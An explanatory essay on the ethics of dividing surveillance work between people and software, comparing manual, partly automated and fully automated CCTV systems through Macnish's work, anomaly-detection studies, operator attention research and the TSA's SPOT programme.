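# Human-machine teaming in surveillance: an ethical comparison of manual, partly automated and autonomous systems

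## How can a person and a machine share the work of watching?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* defines surveillance as close and sustained attention to a particular person or group for a particular reason. This includes tapping a telephone or training a dog to smell drugs, as well as looking at a screen, but not idly watching strangers from a café table. Police forces, shops, employers, railways and armies now collect far more material from cameras and sensors than their staff can look at, so software does some of the work. Human-machine teaming, in its broad sense, means that people and software divide a task between them, and much of the ethical argument in surveillance is about how they divide it.

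### Who filters and who decides

Any surveillance system has four jobs: collecting material, filtering it, judging what it shows and acting on that judgement. A camera, microphone or database collects the material. A person or a machine then filters it by picking out the few moments that deserve attention. The judgement might be whether a man is breaking into a car or tying his shoe, and the action might be sending a guard, issuing a fine or doing nothing.

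In *Unblinking Eyes* (2012), a paper on automating closed-circuit television (CCTV), the philosopher Kevin Macnish distinguishes three levels of automation by who filters the material and who decides what to do about it. In manual surveillance, a person does both. In partial automation, which Macnish defends, software filters and a person decides. In full automation, software does both. A system is partly automated only if the person is involved while events are still unfolding, so having an auditor review last month's decisions does not make a fully automated system partly automated.

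The town-centre control room is the standard case of manual surveillance. Operators sit in front of a wall of monitors, choose which ones to look at, steer the cameras and call the police. According to Macnish, Worcester City Council had a single employee watching up to 100 monitors in 2011, so the employee must have filtered out most of the footage by not looking at it.

Software that monitors a station or an airport for abandoned bags partly automates surveillance. It raises an alert, and an operator looks at the footage and decides whether to send somebody. Some systems let the operator keep viewing every camera, while others show only what the software has flagged. Macnish calls operators of the first kind of system unblinkered and those of the second blinkered.

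The usual example of full automation is a speed camera that measures a car's speed, reads its number plate and issues the fine. The National Law Review's *Assessing GDPR Guidelines Part I* (2017) reports that European regulators' guidelines on the EU's data-protection law use speed cameras that generate a ticket to illustrate automated decision-making. But not all speed cameras work this way, and a driver who receives a fine cannot tell whether an officer was involved. In the Netherlands, officers assess the photographs from fixed speed cameras and establish the offence, according to *besluit n.a.v. WOO-verzoek van 20 oktober 2023* (2024), a reply by the CJIB, the national fine-collection agency, to a freedom-of-information request.

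The same country also issues some fines without a person reviewing them. Its vehicle authority periodically compares the register of number plates with inspection and insurance records, and a computer identifies the offenders. In 2015, an appeal court objected that this process fined people in every case without doing enough to ensure that special circumstances would be considered. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in February 2016. In Kooiman and Van der Steur's *Vragen van het lid Kooiman (SP) aan de Minister* (2016), the justice minister, replying to a member of parliament, saw no reason to change the policy.

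| System | Collects | Filters | Judges | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town control room (manual) | Cameras | Operator | Operator | Police or guards |
| Abandoned-bag alerts (partial) | Cameras | Software | Operator | Guards |
| Dutch fixed speed camera (partial) | Camera | Camera | Officer | Fine-collection system |
| Speed camera that issues the fine (full) | Camera | Software | Software | Software |

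### A finer scale

Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, had drawn up more detailed scales long before 2012. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, set out the best-known one, a ten-level scale by the engineers Sheridan and Verplank. At level 1, a person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 4, the computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take. At level 5, the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it informs the person in plenty of time to stop it. At level 7, it does the job and reports afterwards. At level 10, it decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

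A single scale is a poor way to describe a system that is highly automated in one respect and barely automated in another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation from low to high: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. These correspond roughly to collecting, filtering, judging and acting. The bag detector has a high level of automation for acquisition and analysis, a low level for decision and none for action, since a guard has to walk across the concourse.

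Macnish knew of such scales but preferred his own because he wanted to focus on who filters the information. His scale makes it harder to classify systems on the border between partial and full automation. For example, a bag detector might send a guard by itself unless the operator presses "cancel" within thirty seconds. It seems partly automated because a person is present in real time, but fully automated because the software's choice stands unless somebody objects. The ten-level scale puts it at level 6, one step above a system that waits for approval. That step matters a good deal when the operator is tired or busy with another alert, because the bag detector will send the guard without a response and the system that waits for approval won't.

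Partly automated systems also differ in which part of the job the machine does. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested twelve professional pilots in a flight simulator on a targeting task under manual, partly automated and fully automated conditions. In the partly automated condition, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot kept final control over releasing the weapon. An operator checking a bag alert, by contrast, still has to identify what is on the screen. The pilots also did a tracking task by hand in all three conditions, and they made more errors at it when targeting was manual than when it was partly or fully automated. Automating one part of the job changed how the pilots did another, which fits the warning by Parasuraman and colleagues that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

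Tsamados and colleagues also collect complaints that the ladder lacks empirical validation and ignores moral responsibility. They add that Sheridan himself considered it a rudimentary idea and never intended it as a guideline. For ethical purposes, Macnish's three categories are a reasonable place to start, as long as one asks of any partly automated system what the person sees and what happens if that person does nothing.

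### Loops, supervisors and teams

Much of the policy debate uses different terms, which were developed for weapons. In the definitions that Tsamados and colleagues quote, a weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and delivers force while an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input. In surveillance, the bag detector that waits for an answer has a person in the loop, the version with the cancel button has one on the loop, and the fining camera has no one in or on the loop. Machine-learning researchers also say "human in the loop" when they mean that human feedback improves a model's predictions, so a sales brochure may use the phrase even if nobody checks the alerts.

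A decision can count as solely automated in law even when a person takes part in it. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, applies that label to any decision without meaningful human involvement in its draft general guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Under its law-enforcement guidance, *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, proper human intervention requires a reviewer to analyse all the available input and output data carefully, carry out more than a token review, and have the authority and competence to change the decision. An operator who clicks "approve" on every alert does not meet that standard, so the system is in effect fully automated.

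The loop terms all describe a person in charge of a tool. Engineers call this supervisory control, and Tsamados and colleagues describe the supervisor's role as a sequence: plan the task, program the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary and learn from the experience. The division of work is largely fixed in advance. In teaming, as they define it, tasks and roles shift during the work and the result comes from the collaboration. Teaming requires a shared picture of the task and of each side's limits, and a way for each side to alert the other when something changes. A supervised bag detector applies its rule and waits for the operator to answer yes or no, whereas a teamed one might report that low sun had made one camera unreliable, hand that camera to the operator, and take it back when the light improved.

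*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines teaming more broadly, as a partnership in which humans and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication. An ordinary bag detector could meet that definition, and Tsamados and colleagues object to definitions this loose. Under their stricter one, the control-room systems described so far count as supervision rather than teaming.

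The word "autonomy" has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues reserve it for systems that determine their own operation, and treat automated systems as dependent on external control. A camera that issues fines does not determine its own operation. It is autonomous only in the limited sense that no person is involved between the photograph and the fine, and in that sense autonomous surveillance is the same as fully automated surveillance.

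### From pixels to an alert

A video camera delivers a grid of coloured dots many times a second. In a typical modern system, a neural network, which is a program that has learned from large numbers of labelled pictures, marks the regions of each frame that resemble a person or a suitcase. Tracking software links those regions from one frame to the next, so that a suitcase seen at 10:02 and again at 10:05 counts as the same one. A rule or another model then checks the tracks for, say, a bag that has stood still for two minutes with nobody within three metres. That test can wrongly flag a bag left with a friend, which is not abandoned. To avoid this, Sochman and Hogg, whose work Macnish describes, modelled pedestrians as if forces acted on them. A person's goal and group attract them, while obstacles and strangers repel them. The software estimates from people's movements who belongs with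 whom, and raises no alert for a bag beside its owner's companion.

Such a chain usually produces a score for how closely the scene matches the pattern. Someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score at which the system raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more real cases and more harmless ones. Macnish illustrates the choice with a deliberately odd example in which terrorists about to destroy a plane almost always walk at 60 metres a minute, and most other people walk faster. Software that flags only that exact pace will miss a terrorist whose limp slows him down. Software that flags anyone walking at 60 metres a minute or slower will include him, but also a great many innocent people.

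### Kinds of error, and why they matter

A false positive is an innocent person or harmless event that the system treats as a target, such as a shopper who has paid but sets off the alarm at the door. A false negative is a real target that the system misses, such as a thief who leaves without setting off the alarm. The base rate is the share of all the people or events under watch that are real targets.

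Whether a result counts as an error depends on what the system is meant to detect. A suitcase forgotten on a bench is a correct detection for a system that looks for unattended bags, but a false positive for one that looks for bombs. Macnish makes the same point with the example of a terrorist who is flying to visit his mother and does not plan to attack the plane. A system meant to stop imminent attacks has not failed if it lets him board.

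Suppose 10,000 bags pass through a station in a day and ten of them are abandoned, a base rate of one in a thousand. The software flags 59 bags, of which nine are abandoned and 50 have an owner close by, so it has made 50 false positives and one false negative. It wrongly flagged only about one in 200 harmless bags, but most of its alerts were false because abandoned bags are so rare. The operator checks all 59 alerts and dismisses 48 of the harmless bags, along with one abandoned bag by mistake. Guards go to the remaining ten bags and find that eight are abandoned and two have owners nearby.

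In Macnish's terms, the 48 harmless bags that the operator dismissed were non-final false positives, because a later check corrected the error before anyone acted. The two with indignant owners were final false positives. The software missed one abandoned bag and the operator missed another. Both are final false negatives unless a cleaner or some other system finds them.

The distinction matters because a false positive does much more harm at some stages than at others. Macnish describes an airport where camera operators pick out suspicious people and watch them for longer. Agents on the ground then observe these people, take some aside for interview, and arrest or release them. A thousand innocent people might attract attention at the start, five hundred at the next stage and only a few at the end. People who are never interviewed may not know they were watched. They still lose some privacy,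 but the inconvenience and the sense of harassment begin with the interview. A designer may deliberately accept many early false positives to avoid missing someone who matters.

Because surveillance imposes such harms, it needs a justification. The tests in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry include whether there is a good cause for it, whether it is necessary (no feasible alternative exists, or the alternatives are worse), and whether the intrusion is in proportion to the aim. Errors affect all of these. Macnish borrows a further test from just war theory, which holds that a war with no chance of success is unjustified. Surveillance that cannot achieve its purpose is likewise gratuitous, and Macnish calls it "pernicious" if it also harms people. False negatives reduce the benefit meant to justify the intrusion, and false positives increase the harm.

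A consequentialist can weigh these errors against each other, but someone who starts from individual rights will also ask what the person did to become liable to surveillance, and a person flagged by a false positive did nothing. How many errors are tolerable depends on what the system is for. In Macnish's view, a single missed bomber is likely to be one too many, while missing a traveller without valid papers is much less serious. A threshold that is defensible at an airport gate may therefore be wrong for a supermarket door.

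## Why might a mixed system be ethically better than either extreme?

Macnish's answer in *Unblinking Eyes* is that people and computers fail in different ways, so a system that combines them can work better than either alone. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Surveillance has costs for the people under watch, so a less effective system is, other things being equal, ethically worse.
2. People watching alone tire, get bored and cannot look at everything, and stereotypes often guide what they do look at.
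3. Software never tires, but it recognises only what its code describes and lacks the common sense to interpret it.
4. Software is therefore good at the first round of filtering, where people are weak, and people are good at judging intentions, where software is weak.
5. So partial automation is the most effective of the three arrangements and, other things being equal, the most justified.

The first premise draws on the just-war test of success, but that test only sets a minimum. A general whose plan has a reasonable chance of success does not have to find the plan with the best chance. Macnish also needs the idea that surveillance should do as little harm as possible for the good it achieves in order to rank three systems that all work to some extent. That idea is plausible provided the purpose is good, but a secret police force becomes ethically worse as it gets better at finding dissidents.

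For the third premise, Macnish imagines a computer that sounds an alarm when someone bends down beside a car for a while. The person may be breaking in, or may be tying a shoelace, stroking a dog or having a coughing fit. A programmer can add an exception for shoelaces, then one for dogs, but there will always be more to add. Such software also misses real threats, because criminals change their behaviour to avoid detection, and someone who carries a bomb without knowing it shows no sign of guilt. Macnish thought that computers would probably lack human common sense "for the foreseeable future".

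### How much should the operator see?

An unblinkered operator, who can still watch every camera, may notice a mugging that the software was never designed to detect. However, this duplicates effort, since the operator spends time watching for things the software would have caught anyway. The operator also remains free to follow whomever they like, which creates more opportunity for prejudice and voyeurism.

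A blinkered operator, who sees only flagged footage, has less opportunity for either, but never sees anything the software misses. Macnish concludes that blinkered systems would generally be better in a perfect world, but that unblinkered ones were better in 2012 because software recognised so few kinds of behaviour. He expected the balance to shift towards blinkered systems as the software improved.

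Macnish also thought the choice between an unblinkered and a blinkered operator depended on the place. An unblinkered operator suits a site where behaviour is varied and unpredictable, the software is poor, the people being watched are much alike and there is little private to see. A blinkered one suits a site with capable software, predictable behaviour and a mixed population, or one where people expect privacy. These criteria can conflict, as on a shopping street where behaviour is unpredictable but the crowd is mixed, and Macnish gives no rule for deciding which matters more.

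Either version needs software that can do the first round of filtering and an operator who actually does the second. Macnish worries most about the operator, who may trust the computer too much. An unblinkered operator may then stop noticing threats that the software does not flag, and a blinkered one may approve every alert. Besides training and supervision, he suggests deliberately leaving in some false alarms. An operator who knows that 60% of alerts are false has a reason to check each one. He offers no evidence that this possible remedy works, and it could backfire if operators start dismissing alerts without looking.

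### When do two checks beat one?

In the railway station described earlier, software acting alone would have sent guards to nine abandoned bags and 50 false alarms. The operator's check prevented 48 of the trips to false alarms but missed one abandoned bag.

A blinkered operator can change the result only by removing alerts, so with the same software and threshold, a blinkered system can never catch more than full automation would. Macnish says that both forms of partial automation may reduce false negatives because the computer may catch what an operator alone would miss, but this is true only in comparison with manual surveillance, not full automation.

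The operator helps mainly by making a lower threshold practical. Suppose the station lowers its threshold so that the software flags all ten abandoned bags and 200 harmless ones. If the operator's error rates stay the same, guards will find about nine abandoned bags and make eight pointless trips. With the software alone at the higher threshold, guards found about as many abandoned bags but made 50 pointless trips.

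This calculation assumes that the operator's mistakes have little to do with the software's. Suppose that in 30 of the original 50 false alarms, a pillar hid the bag's owner from the camera. The operator, looking at the same picture, cannot see the owner either. If the operator approves all 30 of those alerts and one of the other 20, guards will make 31 pointless trips instead of two. An unblinkered operator could switch to a camera on the other side of the pillar, but a blinkered one might not be able to. Blinkering can therefore remove the independent information that makes a second check useful.

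The calculation also assumes that the operator keeps checking when the number of alerts rises from 59 to 210. If the operator approves everything, the station makes all the errors of full automation and still pays the operator's salary. Macnish's claim that partial automation would remain preferable even if its flaws could not be resolved is too strong, because a blinkered system with a completely complacent operator is no more effective than full automation.

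### Does software still lack common sense?

Macnish's third premise has dated the most. He had in mind software that follows explicit rules for each kind of behaviour. A vision-language model learns from huge numbers of images and texts and can answer questions about a picture in ordinary language. An operator can ask it whether the man beside the car is breaking in or tying his shoe, so nobody has to write an exception for tying shoes.

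The answers are often right, but many are wrong. In *Thinking with Cameras*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked models which of ten kinds of event appeared in each of 1,000 surveillance videos. There were 100 videos of each kind, so guessing would score about 10%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 59.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 57.6%. A model that the researchers had trained on surveillance footage scored 75.6%, but it could still mistake running for walking or miss a fall. In *SOVABench*, Rabasseda, Nasrollahi and Escalera (2026) found that leading models also struggled to distinguish actions involving vehicles, which matter for Macnish's example, even where people generally find the distinction easy.

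An operator must also notice that something is happening. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) cut surveillance videos into clips of one to three seconds and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and now outdated model, whether each showed anything abnormal. When the question was general, the model usually caught fewer than 10% of the abnormal clips in the better-known of their two collections. When the question listed the kinds of event to look for, the model caught at most 53%, and about 80% of the clips it flagged were abnormal.

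*Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a similar "normality bias". Vision-language models often fail to recognise crime and instead describe it as something milder, partly because their training data contains far more ordinary scenes than criminal ones.

Macnish imagines software that raises an alarm whenever someone bends down beside a car, and an operator who can dismiss the false alarms. A model with a normality bias is more likely to make the opposite mistake and classify a thief as a man tying his shoe. An operator who sees only the alerts cannot correct that mistake, because no alert appears.

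#### What is normal here?

Much of what Macnish calls common sense is knowledge of a particular place. Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?*, give the example of a fight at a boxing match, which is normal in the ring but alarming in the audience. They compared several detection methods on a large collection of crime videos from many places and on footage of a single street, where the abnormal events included jaywalking and illegal parking. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal frame higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

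Four methods designed to work across many scenes scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on the crime videos. On the street footage, three of them scored between 0.49 and 0.56, and the fourth classified every frame as normal. Two methods that had learned what was normal on that street did better, at 0.67, which is still weak. An operator who has watched the same street for a year also knows what is normal there, such as where people usually park.

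Mishra and Stricker (2026), in *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection*, identify one reason for such failures. A runner is normal on a track and abnormal on a motorway. A detector that compresses the runner and the setting into a single summary can end up with the same summary for both scenes, and it will then get one of them wrong. Their system avoids this by representing the subject and its surroundings separately, and it outperformed earlier systems of its type. The problem therefore lies in a particular design and may not be permanent.

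Training software on each site also has a drawback, because what it learns may not transfer to other sites. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) tested simple detectors that learn what normal footage looks like and flag whatever differs from it, without reasoning in language as vision-language models do. Their average AUC was 0.704 on the footage collection they had learned from and 0.499 on others.

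Even on familiar footage, a threshold low enough to catch 90% of abnormal frames typically produced about 26,000 false alarms an hour. Rashidi counts each frame separately, at ten a second, whereas a real system would merge neighbouring frames into one alert. But the false alarms still make up more than two-thirds of the 36,000 frames in an hour, so the software would filter out very little.

#### Does this favour a blinkered operator, or none?

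A recent police tool shows both the appeal and the drawback of a blinkered system. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that takes one frame a second from recorded video and has a vision-language model answer a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it shows a fight. A "yes" selects the frame for an officer to examine but does not count as a finding that a crime took place. An unclear answer produces no alert. The most reliable of the four models tested cut review time by more than 85%.

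That model flagged something in just over 66% of the 950 videos, even though they all came from categories such as assault, arson and shoplifting, and the question named the category each time. An officer who looked only at flagged frames would therefore have seen nothing from up to a third of the videos. That may be acceptable when the footage would otherwise go unwatched and the officer can go back to the recording. It is harder to accept in a live control room, where a missed assault continues with nobody watching.

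These studies probably understate what software can do, since none of them tested the strongest models available in late 2026. But a control room has to run its software on every camera all day, which is partly why Cavasin and colleagues chose fairly small models that are cheap to run. For open-ended watching of public places, the evidence still supports Macnish's preference for an unblinkered operator. A blinkered operator is easier to defend where the target is narrow and the software has proved reliable at that site.

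Better software would be a problem for Macnish's argument. He insists that the operator should stay however good the software becomes, and says that removing the operator would be "complacency on a societal level". But his case rests on efficacy, particularly people's better judgement. If software came to judge alerts as well as people do, the operator would mainly add delay and wrongly dismiss some alerts. Macnish's reasoning for preferring blinkered to unblinkered operators would then also support full automation. To reject full automation, he would need a different kind of reason, for example that somebody must answer for the decision or that a suspect should be able to explain himself to a person.

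### Where does efficacy fit in just surveillance?

Macnish went on to develop a wider theory in which efficacy is only one consideration. It appears in his doctoral thesis, *Just surveillance?* (2013), and in an article, *Just Surveillance* (2014), which adapts nine principles from the just war tradition. Seven concern the decision to begin surveillance, which he calls *jus ad speculandum*:

- There is a just cause.
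- The real intention matches that cause.
- A proper authority carries out the surveillance.
- It is necessary, because less harmful options have failed or would not work.
- There is a declaration of intent, such as a sign or a brightly painted speed camera.
- It has a reasonable chance of success.
- The expected harm is in proportion to the cause.

The other two principles, *jus in speculando*, concern how surveillance is done. The methods must be proportionate and must discriminate, which here means targeting appropriate people and sparing others as far as possible. Macnish argues that surveillance that meets all nine principles is justified, and that every principle except proper authority is also necessary. The theory covers only adults who have not consented to being watched.

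A system can satisfy some of these principles and still be wrong. Macnish discusses Hewlett-Packard, which monitored employees' telephone conversations to find the source of a leak. The company may have had a just cause, but listening to its whole workforce, including their calls to doctors and spouses, could still have been disproportionate. Similarly, a camera network may have a good chance of success because its software and operator work well together, yet still be unnecessary.

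The principle of discrimination is hard to apply to automated cameras. Surveillance is often meant to find out who is guilty, so nobody knows beforehand who the appropriate targets are. Macnish's solution is to judge the decision to watch someone by the evidence available at the time. Watching someone is justified if the evidence against them was strong, even if they turn out to be innocent, but watching them without any evidence violates the principle whatever it reveals. Software that scans a station concourse examines everyone, with no prior evidence against any of them. One could reply that targeting starts only when an operator looks at an alert, but that depends on whether a machine's scan counts as surveillance.

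The sociologist Gary Marx questions the principle in a reply to Macnish, *Toward an Imperial System of Surveillance Ethics* (2014). He considers a catastrophic contagious disease that gives no grounds for suspecting one person more than another. Checking everyone then seems fairer than singling people out. The same could be said of a luggage scanner at an airport.

Marx also thinks that the framework fits situations of conflict best and doesn't cover others, such as care, well enough. He objects, too, that it doesn't sufficiently treat surveillance as a series of stages, from selecting subjects and collecting data to interpreting the data, acting on it and deciding what happens to it. Different wrongs tend to occur at different stages. For instance, discrimination is most likely when subjects are selected, and damage to reputation is most likely when data is kept or passed on. In a partly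 automated system, software handles some stages and people handle others, so a single verdict on the whole system can hide a problem at one stage.

In *Response*, Macnish (2014) also answered other critics from the same exchange. Eric Stoddart doubted that anything as broad as surveillance could have its own ethics, and Macnish replied that medicine and business are just as broad. Elin Palm proposed a further stage of assessment, which would require operators to replace an overly intrusive system with a less invasive one. Macnish welcomed a review after the event, partly as a way to compensate people who had been wrongly watched, but said that his existing principles already required continual reassessment. If so, an organisation would also have to reconsider its choice between blinkered and unblinkered operators as its software improved.

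These replies concern the general framework, and none tests the 2012 claim that people and software complement each other. Macnish's later book, *The Ethics of Surveillance*, did little to update that claim. In the review *You Are Being Watched*, O'Hara (2018) found a "technology-shaped hole" in the book and very little about machine learning.

*Unblinking Eyes* also lists what it leaves out. It concentrates on harm to individuals and does not examine how automated surveillance affects society, for instance by making people cautious about what they do in public or making constant watching seem normal. It mentions abuse and function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes other than its original one, but does not pursue them. Macnish asks whether the bag-detection project he studied could be used to single out ethnic or religious groups, and whether a system installed to catch terrorists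 that only ever found lost children would be successful enough to be justified.

Function creep has become easier since he wrote. Making a bag detector detect something else used to require new code. With a system like the one Cavasin and colleagues describe, an operator only has to replace the word "fighting" in the question with another, such as "protesting".

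## What do people miss when they watch alone?

The case for adding software depends on how much people miss when they watch without it. Experiments show that they miss a great deal, though not always for the reasons usually given.

### How many screens can one person watch?

In 1973, Tickner and Poulton asked people to watch several television pictures of a prison at once and report suspicious events. Participants detected 83% of the events with four monitors, 84% with nine and 64% with sixteen, according to *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013). The share of events they missed more than doubled between nine monitors and sixteen.

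Operators in real control rooms often have far more to watch. Worcester's single employee with up to 100 monitors was not an isolated case. Glasgow had eight operators for 420 monitors in 2007, according to *Unblinking Eyes*, and Stainer and colleagues cite a survey of eleven control rooms with between 27 and 520 cameras per operator. In another survey they cite, half of the operators felt comfortable with no more than four screens at a time. *Not the Usual Suspects* (2010), a field study of 13 control rooms, reports too many cameras, too few operators and poor-quality recordings. Earlier researchers had identified the same problems, but control rooms had not improved their designs in a decade.

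We can't use Tickner and Poulton's figures to work out how much one person would miss on 100 monitors, partly because operators don't try to watch them all. Stainer and colleagues fitted eye trackers to two police operators in Dundee, who had about 100 cameras and a wall of 47 monitors. Both spent more than 90% of their time looking at a single desk monitor that could show any camera. One changed camera about every 27 seconds and the other about every 62. At those rates, an operator going through 100 cameras in turn would take between 45 minutes and an hour and three-quarters to get back to the first, so even a perfectly alert operator will miss most of what happens on a network of that size.

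### Does attention collapse after 20 minutes?

*Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015) tested whether 42 full-time CCTV operators got worse at spotting four types of behaviour over a 90-minute video. As a group, they did not, despite the common claim that an operator's attention collapses after about 20 minutes.

The researchers then added 31 novices and divided the operators into generalists and specialists by the kind of surveillance they did at work. Novices and generalists did get worse as the video went on. Specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved, so the overall figure probably hid the generalists' decline.

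Other experiments suggest that what people miss depends on picture quality as well as on the person watching. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) describes one in which participants had to tell someone reaching for a gun from someone reaching for a hairdryer. Their detection rate fell over time only when the picture was poor.

So 20 minutes is not a general limit, although some people's attention does fade. More worryingly, the 73 people in the study by Donald and colleagues detected only about half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. Shorter shifts might help novices and generalists. But the operators as a group did no worse late in the video than early on, so tiredness is unlikely to be the main reason they missed so much.

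### Looking without seeing

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible but unexpected because one's attention is on something else. In the best-known experiment, Simons and Chabris asked 192 people to watch a film and count a basketball team's passes. A person in a gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked through the game, and 46% of the viewers did not notice.

Näsholm and colleagues adapted this experiment to CCTV. Their 171 participants included 84 soldiers who monitored cameras as part of their duties. Everyone watched a scene in an alley in which four people scuffled, appeared to deal drugs and stole a bicycle. The participants described anything suspicious aloud, as if to a colleague nearby. During the scene, a woman appeared in the background for nine seconds. In one version she left a parcel on the ground, and in the other she was dressed as a pirate,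 with a parrot on her shoulder.

Questioning afterwards showed that 55% of those who saw the parcel version had missed her, as had 79% of those who saw the pirate version. All 20 people in a separate test who knew to look for her found her, so she was not hard to see. The soldiers did no better than the civilians. Watching for 43 minutes rather than two also made no significant difference, though those who watched for longer may have relaxed during the dull part and paid attention again when the scuffle began.

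Those figures count people as having missed her if they noticed somebody but got the description wrong, like the participant who reported a "man with a saxophone". On a more generous count, only 24% missed the woman with the parcel. However, 54% of viewers of that version never mentioned anyone in the background while the scene was playing. The second figure matters more for a control room, because a guard can respond only to what the operator reports at the time.

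This was a single staged scene, and it was reasonable to concentrate on the theft. But the result weakens the case for relying on an operator who can watch for anything, since one incident may keep them too busy to notice another. A bag detector would have kept checking for parcels throughout the theft.

Change blindness is a related failure, in which people do not notice a large change because a brief interruption hides the moment it happens. In an experiment by the psychologists Simons and Levin, a stranger asked a pedestrian for directions. As they talked, two people carried a door between the stranger and the pedestrian, and a different person took the stranger's place behind it. About half the pedestrians kept talking without noticing.

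Such interruptions are common in control rooms. In Dundee, some monitors switched every few seconds between as many as five cameras, and many cameras panned automatically. If a bag appears while the camera is pointing elsewhere, the operator sees no movement that would draw attention to it. There is less direct evidence of change blindness in CCTV, though. Näsholm and colleagues argue that one surveillance study that mentioned change blindness had really found inattentional blindness.

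### Why are rare targets easier to miss?

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it with a simulated luggage-screening task, as Näsholm and colleagues report. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. One plausible explanation is that people who almost never find anything give up on each image sooner.

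This gives software a second use besides reducing the workload. In the railway station example, 0.1% of all bags were abandoned, compared with about 15% of those the software flagged. If the prevalence effect works in a control room as it does in the laboratory, the operator should miss a smaller share of abandoned bags among the alerts than in the full stream.

The effect also limits how far the station can lower its threshold. With 210 alerts for ten abandoned bags, fewer than 5% of the alerts are real, so the operator would probably miss more of the real ones than the earlier calculation assumed.

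### SPOT, a filter made of people

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran one of the largest programmes of manual surveillance, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). Pairs of officers at airport checkpoints watched the queue, chatted to some passengers and looked for listed signs of stress, fear or deception. Each sign was worth a number of points, which the officers added up in their heads. If both officers agreed that a passenger had passed a threshold, they took the passenger aside for questioning and a search. If the passenger then scored more points, or the officers found something like a forged document, they called the police.

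In 2010, the Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published figures for May 2004 to August 2008:

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Boarded a plane at a SPOT airport | About 2 billion | |
| Questioned and searched | 151,943 | About 1 in 13,000 |
| Referred to police | 14,104 | 9% |
| Arrested | 1,083 | 8% |

The 2 billion passengers Macnish describes as observed include some whom no officer looked at, and the 14,104 described as interviewed were referred to the police, who could let them go without asking any questions.

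TSA identified no direct link to terrorism for any of the people arrested. The police arrested 39% of them for being in the country illegally, 19% on outstanding warrants, and most of the others for forged documents or suspected drugs. Over five weeks in 2007, nearly 90% of the arrests at one major airport were for immigration status, according to a TSA document obtained by The Intercept (2015). GAO found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports, at least 23 times in total.

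#### Did SPOT fail?

Politicians and journalists called the programme a failure because it had not caught a terrorist. Macnish objects that whether it failed depends on whom it was meant to catch, which the TSA never made clear. If the target included ordinary criminals, the 1,083 arrests were successes and the other 13,021 people referred to the police were false positives. If the target was only terrorists, all 14,104 referrals were false positives.

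The 16 alleged plotters were false negatives only if SPOT was meant to catch any terrorist who was flying, not just one about to attack a plane. Macnish calls this broader aim "ambitious to the point of fantasy", because a terrorist on an innocent trip has no reason to behave suspiciously. But at least two of the 16 had reason to fear discovery, since one was flying to Somalia to join terrorists and the other to Pakistan for terrorist training. SPOT officers were trained to recognise that fear.

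Macnish also counts final false positives only from the referral to the police, which is too late. SPOT officers had already questioned and searched all 151,943 people at the second stage. Those passengers knew they were under suspicion, and a search is an action against someone. If we count from that stage, SPOT produced 150,860 final false positives, even if every arrest was a success.

#### What did later reviews find?

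TSA (2010) defended the programme by citing more than 1,800 arrests and, in particular, a person found with explosive components at Orlando airport in 2008. Such cases cannot show whether officers did better than random selection would have. A 2011 study by the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, compared the two methods at 43 airports and concluded that SPOT identified substantially more high-risk passengers than random selection did.

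GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) rejected that conclusion. The officers knew which passengers were in the random group. Those passengers also started with few or no points, so they were less likely to reach the threshold for calling the police, and no one could be arrested unless the police were called. At one airport, officers chose "random" passengers by calling out whatever number came to mind.

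GAO examined reviews covering more than 400 studies of lie detection. People who judged by behaviour were correct about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 49 airports in 2011 and 2012, SPOT officers selected about 61,000 passengers for questioning and a search, and the police arrested 365 of them, or 0.6%.

TSA then shortened its list of signs, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found no valid evidence for 28 of the remaining 36. Of the 178 sources that TSA cited, 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. GAO also noted that year that TSA had data on how well its explosives-detection dogs worked, but none for behaviour detection. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), TSA ended the stand-alone programme and abolished the officers' post in early fiscal year 2018, though some screeners kept using the technique, mostly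 alongside dog teams.

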